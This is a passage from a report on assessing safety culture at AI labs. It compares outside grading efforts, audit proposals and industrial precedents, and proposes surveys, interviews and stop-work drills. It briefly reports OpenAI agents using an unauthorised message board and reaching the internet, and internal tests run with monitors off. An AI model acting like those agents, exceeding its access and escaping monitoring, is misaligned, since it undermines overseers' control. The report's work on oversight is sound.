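One possible explanation is that the survey described the crew accurately but missed how the company planned its work. *Vulnerability and imagination in the Snorre A gas blowout and recovery* (Wackers and Coeckelbergh, 2008) attributes the accident to a business culture that subjected safety-critical work to the pursuit of better performance, and credits the crew's imagination with preventing a disaster. If this is right, the platform could have had capable, committed workers and still been dangerous.

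Boskeljon-Horst and colleagues thought a more detailed questionnaire might do better. They had surveyed a Dutch air force helicopter squadron in 2013, a few weeks before one of its helicopters hit a light post with its rotor blades while taxiing. Each of the survey's 28 items gave five descriptions of how people might behave, one for each level of maturity, in random order. Respondents chose the description that best fitted their squadron.

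The most common survey answers suggested that the squadron was very mature in how it balanced safety against its mission and in how it decided when to break rules, but an independent investigation identified both areas as causes of the accident. The survey showed some signs of trouble. On one item, 32 per cent of respondents chose a description in which people also broke rules for operational advantage.

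The paper's title says that such assessments "inversely predict safety outcomes", but these cases don't support so strong a conclusion. Only 31 of the squadron's 76 members responded, and the researchers chose to study the squadron because it had an accident. The comparison leaves out units that scored well and had no accident. Investigators also look for what went wrong, so their reports will usually be more critical than a survey of normal work. The two cases show that a good score can't rule out serious weaknesses, but they don't show that it makes an accident more likely.

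### Combining surveys with other methods

Rolfsen concluded from the Norwegian railway study that assessors should not rely on questionnaires alone. He had a commercial interest in more extensive studies because he worked for DNV, the consultancy that carried out the assessment. But he had good evidence. The railway's questionnaires met the usual standards of reliability and validity and still gave a misleading picture of how staff reported mistakes.

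Combining methods can help correct for the weaknesses of each. A survey can show that a refinery's operators are much more worried than its managers, interviews can explain why, and an inspection can establish whether the equipment is neglected. This works best if the methods do not share a weakness. Fear that keeps staff from answering a questionnaire honestly may also affect what they tell an interviewer, but it does not affect a physical measurement such as the pressure behind a metal disc. Brundage and colleagues recommend a similar mixture for AI companies, with interviews, access to internal records and criteria that the companies cannot easily game.

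No study as large as the injury research has tested whether combined assessments predict disasters. These assessments are more clearly useful when they find specific faults, such as the discs at Whiting, because a company can fix those without knowing how likely they were to cause an accident.

An organisation may be unable to fix a weakness it finds in its culture. After the 2010 assessment, the Norwegian agency held safety workshops for all employees and pushed staff to report more incidents. DNV returned in 2011 and found that the agency had put considerable effort into these measures. But the organisational weaknesses that the measures were meant to correct also affected how the agency carried them out, so Rolfsen recommended that it first improve how it managed change.

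## What have assessments of AI labs' safety culture found?

The organisations that grade AI labs have worked mostly from the outside, whereas the panels that reviewed BP and Boeing interviewed hundreds of employees and read thousands of pages of internal documents. The graders have found that companies' written safety commitments are often vague, and that several companies have treated critics worse than they promised in their own policies. They have learned much less about what staff do when a safety concern threatens a deadline.

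### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute published the fourth edition of its AI Safety Index in July 2026. It graded nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, plans for controlling very powerful AI, governance and accountability, and information sharing. Its staff collected company documents, research papers, test results and news reports up to 3 June. They also sent each company 35 questions, which Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and the Chinese company Z.ai answered.

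Seven outside experts then gave each company a grade from A+ (4.3 points) to F (0) in the areas they knew best. The institute set no fixed weights, so each reviewer decided which indicators mattered most. The institute averaged the reviewers' grades in each area, then averaged the six area grades.

| Company | Overall score | Overall grade | Governance and accountability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | C+ | B |
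| OpenAI | 2.28 | C or C+ (the institute prints both) | C |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C | C- |
| Meta | 1.32 | D+ | D+ |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | D- | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | D- | D- |
| xAI | 0.65 | F | F |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | F | F |
| Mistral | 0.33 | F | F |

Of the four governance indicators, "reporting culture" comes closest to safety culture. Reviewers used leaders' behaviour, outside evidence and past incidents to judge whether employees could safely report concerns about AI. They found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Alibaba had not lived up to their own whistleblowing policies. The evidence included complaints of retaliation at Google DeepMind, and Alibaba Cloud's treatment of an employee who reported a sexual assault.

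The reporting culture indicator has no grade of its own and little influence on a company's overall grade. If a reviewer weighted all four governance indicators equally, it would make up about 4 per cent of that grade (1/4 × 1/6). A company that went from an F to an A on reporting culture would gain only 0.17 points overall (4.0/24), which is less than the gap between OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

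Reviewers also disagreed about DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral, which have no known whistleblowers. Some saw little to evaluate, while others gave weight to the absence of reported retaliation. That absence is weak evidence, because there would also be no public cases if employees were too afraid to speak up.

The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that its focus on practices it can observe "may undervalue crucial but hard-to-measure factors such as safety culture". It cannot assess what companies spend on protecting model weights, because they rarely disclose it, and it has to assume that their official reports are true. It also keeps individual reviewers' grades confidential, so readers can't see how much the reviewers disagreed. Some reviewers have strong views about the industry, including David Krueger, who called the companies' lack of progress on safety plans "scandalous" in a comment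 on the institute's website.

OpenAI's grade for risk assessment shows how much an outside review can miss. Reviewers ranked the company first in this area, with a C+, for its broad range of tests and its use of outside testers. But by the time the institute stopped collecting evidence, OpenAI's staff had already seen agents using an unauthorised message board and reaching the internet, which no outsider could have known in June. The institute did notice a related weakness from public evidence, and criticised OpenAI for completing outside tests only after it had begun using a model widely within the company.

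### Scoring what companies write

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), a narrower assessment by SaferAI, a nonprofit that studies how companies manage AI risks, scored the safety frameworks of 12 companies against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as nuclear power, aviation and finance. A framework scores 0 per cent on a criterion it doesn't mention, 50 per cent for moderate treatment with important gaps, and 75 per cent for substantial detail. Firm commitments score higher than phrases such as "may consider".

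Anthropic scored highest with 34 per cent, just ahead of OpenAI with 33, and the Canadian company Cohere came last with 8. The median was 18 per cent. A company that copied the best-scoring passage on every criterion would have scored 54 per cent. The gap between this combined score and the median was widest in governance, at 75 per cent against 20. Stelling and colleagues suggest that companies have not adopted some practices they could borrow from other industries, such as internal audit, and that nobody may yet know how to do some other parts of AI risk management well.

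Three of the criteria concern culture: whether leaders express a strong commitment to managing risk, whether the company has a "strong risk culture", and whether it encourages people to speak up. A framework can score well on risk culture by promising to build one or by describing measures that contribute to it, such as training and safety drills. Eight of the 12 companies scored 10 per cent or less. Anthropic scored 50 per cent for requiring regular training in information security. xAI also scored 50 per cent, for saying that it might survey employees about future developments in AI, although such a survey could gather their forecasts without measuring whether they trust their managers.

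The chipmaker NVIDIA, which also develops AI models, had the highest score for risk culture, 75 per cent. Its framework describes "embedding risk-aware practices into the daily work of engineers" and other staff, with continuing training and open discussion. The company's full governance score puts that figure in context:

| Part of governance | Weight | NVIDIA's score | Points towards the total |
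|---|---|---|---|
| Decision-making | 25% | 44% | 10.9 |
| Advice and challenge | 20% | 35% | 7.0 |
| Audit | 20% | 0% | 0 |
| Oversight by the board and others | 20% | 0% | 0 |
| Culture | 10% | 37% | 3.7 |
| Transparency | 5% | 37% | 1.8 |
| **Total** | 100% | | **23.4** |

NVIDIA's culture score is 37 per cent, the average of 25 per cent for leaders' commitment, 10 per cent for encouraging people to speak up and 75 per cent for the third component. If its framework had not mentioned risk culture at all, its governance score would have been 2.5 points lower and its overall score about 0.6 points lower.

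NVIDIA's score of 75 per cent means that it has made a fairly detailed public commitment. This is useful because a customer or regulator can now ask how many engineers took the training and when the last drill was. But the score does not measure whether NVIDIA does these things, and it would be the same if NVIDIA held a drill every month or had never held one. NVIDIA also scored zero for audit and oversight, which means that its framework names no auditor or board committee that would check.

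Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that a company may do more than it publishes or may fail to keep its promises. They cite xAI, which released Grok 4 without the test results it had committed to share in its framework.

A framework can also omit something that the company has published elsewhere. SaferAI gave OpenAI 25 per cent for encouraging staff to speak up, because OpenAI's framework includes no promise to protect them from retaliation, and gave xAI 75 per cent because xAI's framework does include one. The Future of Life Institute, which examined whistleblowing arrangements more broadly, ranked the two companies in the opposite order, scoring OpenAI 5.4 out of 10 and xAI below 1.

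When the two agree, it is weaker confirmation than it seems, because the institute takes its indicators for safety frameworks from SaferAI and draws on the evidence SaferAI collected, though the institute's own reviewers decide the grades. SaferAI also helped write the framework of G42, an AI company in the United Arab Emirates, which came third. SaferAI disclosed this and published its reasons for all 780 scores, so readers can check whether it was too generous.

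### Europe's commitment on risk culture

The EU's Code of Practice asks for more than a sentence in a framework. Companies that sign its chapter on safety and security commit to promoting a healthy risk culture. The code gives examples of what this looks like:

- Leaders explain the safety framework to staff.
- Staff can challenge decisions about serious risks.
- The people who assess risks have enough independence, and their incentives do not encourage them to play risks down.
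- Anonymous surveys find that staff are comfortable raising concerns.
- Staff use the internal reporting channels, and the company acts on what they report.

These examples resemble the nuclear industry's traits of a healthy safety culture, and the survey would supply the evidence that outside assessors lack. But because they are only examples, a company can argue that it has kept its commitment without running a survey or publishing the results.

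Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral have signed the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta refused to sign. Signing is weak evidence of a good safety culture, since Mistral signed but ranked last in the AI Safety Index.

Signatories send their frameworks to the EU's AI Office, which supervises developers of the most capable models. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to demand information and fine a company up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. An official could start checking whether a signatory takes risk culture seriously by asking for its latest staff survey.

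### The proposal for frontier AI auditing

Miles Brundage, who used to lead policy research at OpenAI, thinks independent auditors should have much more access. *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits* (Kahn, 2026) reported in January that Brundage had founded the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) to promote this. The same month, he and his colleagues set out four AI assurance levels (AALs), which indicate how much confidence an audit can provide. Their cost estimates are very uncertain.

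| Level | Length and cost | How auditors would examine the organisation | What they could miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Weeks to a few months; $300,000 to $600,000 | Read documents the company provides and interview key staff about who reports to whom | Gaps between documents and practice; deliberate concealment |
| AAL-2 | Months; about $1 million or more | Read decision records and logs of concerns; interview staff in safety, security, policy and product teams | Problems outside the sample; sophisticated fraud |
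| AAL-3 | Several years; several million dollars a year | Follow major decisions as they happen, read internal messages about safety and assess safety culture across teams | Extremely sophisticated deception |
| AAL-4 | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Send several independent teams, inspect without warning and reward whistleblowers | Methods of evasion that nobody has thought of |

The authors recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. They want auditors to assess the whole company, because an accurate finding about one product can mislead people about the rest. In the case of OpenAI's break-in, an auditor who tested GPT-5.6 Sol as customers use it, with its safeguards on, could have approved it without learning that OpenAI ran internal tests with its monitors off.

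Auditors would look for signs of a company's safety culture by comparing its rules with how its staff behave. At AAL-2, for example, they would read the company's release checklists and then ask staff in several departments how it makes decisions in practice. If interviewees described people cutting corners in one area, auditors could look there for missing safeguards. Brundage and colleagues class culture as slow to change and suggest examining it in depth once or twice a year, with extra reviews after serious incidents. Twice a year seems more suitable for a lab that is hiring quickly, since new hires may soon make up much of its staff.

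The proposal leaves a full assessment of safety culture until AAL-3, which it says might become possible in early 2027. This is later than necessary. AAL-3 is difficult mainly because auditors would need new technology, such as reliable records of how a company uses all its chips. Auditors could survey and interview employees without that technology, as the Baker Panel did at BP's refineries in 2006.

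In *The Launch of AVERI*, Brundage describes AVERI as an action-oriented think tank with plans for some pilot projects. It does not mainly intend to carry out audits itself. METR's investigations of misbehaving agents at OpenAI and Anthropic this year share some features of the proposed audits, including access to private records, but they are poor substitutes for an assessment of culture because METR mainly studied the agents. Legislation may increase demand for audits, since Illinois's SB 315 requires independent ones.

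### How this compares with BP and Boeing

| Assessment | Survey of employees | Interviews with employees | Documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| BP's refineries, 2007 | 7,451 responses | More than 700 people | More than 340,000 pages, mostly internal |
| Boeing, 2024 | Seven existing surveys | More than 250 | More than 4,000 pages, internal |
| SaferAI's ratings, 2025 | None | None | More than 100 pages, public |
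| AI Safety Index, 2026 | None | None | Public documents and five companies' answers |

SaferAI and the Future of Life Institute relied mainly on what companies wrote about themselves. Who wrote this evidence matters more than how long it is, because Boeing also looked good when judged on evidence of this kind.

Labs could find out how common a problem is by surveying all staff anonymously. Public accounts from dissatisfied employees can't show this. In 2025 Anthropic surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers and interviewed 53 about how AI was changing their work, then published the results. Anthropic could use similar methods to ask staff whether they would report a mistake.

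### An assessment that a lab could run now

An assessment of a lab like those done at BP or Boeing would have four main parts. Together they would cost far less than a continuous audit because none requires access to model weights.

A confidential survey would go to all employees and to contractors who work with models. The questions should describe specific situations, since managers at Norway's railway agency gave inflated answers to questions containing the word "safety". Respondents could say whether they have seen a model or agent do something worrying in the past six months, whether they reported it, and what happened next. They could also say whether they would pause an expensive training run without asking a manager.

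The assessors should compare managers' answers with those of other staff, and safety teams' answers with those of product teams. They should also ask the same questions at several labs. BP's panel had no such comparison between companies. If 30 per cent of staff at one lab are afraid to challenge a launch date, it matters whether the figure at other labs is 5 per cent or 50.

**Interviews** would explain the survey results. The assessors, not the company, should choose the interviewees, most of them at random. If managers have brushed aside a serious concern from 10 per cent of employees, the chance that 30 random interviews include at least one of those employees is

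1 − 0.9³⁰ ≈ 0.96, or 96 per cent.

If it has happened to only 2 per cent, the chance falls to 45 per cent. Random interviews are therefore good at finding common problems but can easily miss a rare one, so anyone else who wants to talk should be able to book an interview privately. Company lawyers should not attend the interviews. Assessors should also speak to employees who left recently, who may be more candid but know less about current practice.

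**Tracing past warnings** would show how the organisation responded to bad news. Assessors could take 30 warnings from monitoring alerts, emails, bug reports and the whistleblowing channel, and establish who saw each one, what that person believed at the time, whether it reached someone with the authority to act, and how long that took. The sample should include false alarms and other warnings that no accident followed, because every decision to carry on would look foolish if assessors looked only at warnings that preceded an accident.

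At OpenAI in early July, this method could have shown that the leaders handling the outage did not know about the agents' message board. No survey would have revealed this, because the leaders did not know they lacked the information.

**Tests of who can stop work** would check whether people with formal authority to do so can use it in practice. Assessors could begin by separately asking an engineer, a team leader and an executive who may halt a particular run and who may restart it. If their answers differ, the lab has a problem it can fix in a day.

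The assessors would then stage drills. With the agreement of one or two senior people, they would send the on-call team a realistic severe alert about a small, cheap run. At OpenAI, they could judge the response against the company's new 30-minute rule for severe alerts. They would record whether staff paused the run, whether a manager pressed them to continue and who approved the restart. METR has tested whether Anthropic's monitors work, and these drills would test how people respond when a monitor raises an alert.

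A few successful drills are weak evidence that staff would stop a real run. If staff would fail to stop a run 26 per cent of the time, they would still pass ten drills in a row about 5 per cent of the time (0.74¹⁰). Staff may also behave differently when the run costs millions of dollars and a launch depends on it. A failed drill is more informative, because assessors can find out at once whether the person misread the alert, lacked permission or feared the consequences.

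Like the reviews of BP and Boeing, such an assessment would be more useful for finding specific faults than for predicting a catastrophe. It might find, for example, a warning that nobody received or an engineer who did not know she could stop a run.

### Confidentiality and independence

Employees will not answer honestly if their managers can identify them. An outside organisation should run the survey, keep the original answers and report results only for groups of, say, ten or more. That minimum is harder to meet at a lab than at a refinery, because an important safety team may have only six members. Assessors could combine its answers with those of similar teams, although they would lose some detail. They should also warn participants that a lawsuit such as California's might lead a court to demand the survey records.

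The lab would have to state in writing what employees may tell the assessors, as Anthropic's latest agreement with METR does. Assessors need to see some secrets, but they can publish the percentages, the main findings and the lab's response without revealing a training method. Brundage and colleagues recommend giving full reports to the board and executives, and in some cases to regulators, with a shorter version for the public. The lab could correct factual errors before publication but could not alter the conclusions. Labs have yet to promise this in their frameworks, and all 12 companies in SaferAI's study scored zero on a commitment not to interfere with outside evaluators' findings.

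Money can influence assessors even if their contracts do not mention results, because those who are too critical may not be hired again. The auditing proposal would bar lead auditors from owning shares in the company and require a waiting period before people move between the auditing firm and the company. It would also limit how much an auditing firm can depend on one client. These rules will be difficult to apply at first because many of the best-qualified people have worked at a lab and still hold its shares. The proposal would allow some of them to advise on narrow technical questions if they disclose their interests.

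At AAL-3, the money would have to come from someone other than the company. A culture assessment could adopt that rule now, for example by using a fund that all the labs pay into, with an independent board that chooses the assessors. BP paid for its own review after a fatal accident and still received a very critical report, but a lab that has had no such accident would be under less pressure to accept a critical assessor.

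### Labs that decline

Financial auditors do not give a company a clean report if it withholds important evidence. Brundage and colleagues want AI auditors likewise to draw an unfavourable conclusion when a lab refuses access without good reason. An independent body would settle disputes over access, because some of the auditors' requests may be unreasonable.

This works only after a lab has agreed to an audit. The four companies that ignored the Future of Life Institute's survey all scored D- or lower, partly because reviewers had less evidence about them, so readers can't tell from the grades whether a company has a poor safety culture or a secretive one. A company already known for secrecy may decide it has little to lose by refusing again.

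Customers and governments can make it harder for labs to refuse assessments. Under the auditing proposal, governments would require audits of the AI systems they buy, with stricter rules for uses such as defence and health. Assessors could also name every lab they invited and say which refused or withdrew, which METR's terms for its May risk report did not allow.

If a lab still refused, assessors could survey its employees without the company's help. They would need to confirm, without recording names, that respondents worked there, and they could not ask for confidential information. The people who replied would probably be unhappier than their colleagues, so the percentages would be unreliable. But if employees from several teams independently described the same ignored warning, a regulator would have a specific reason to investigate.
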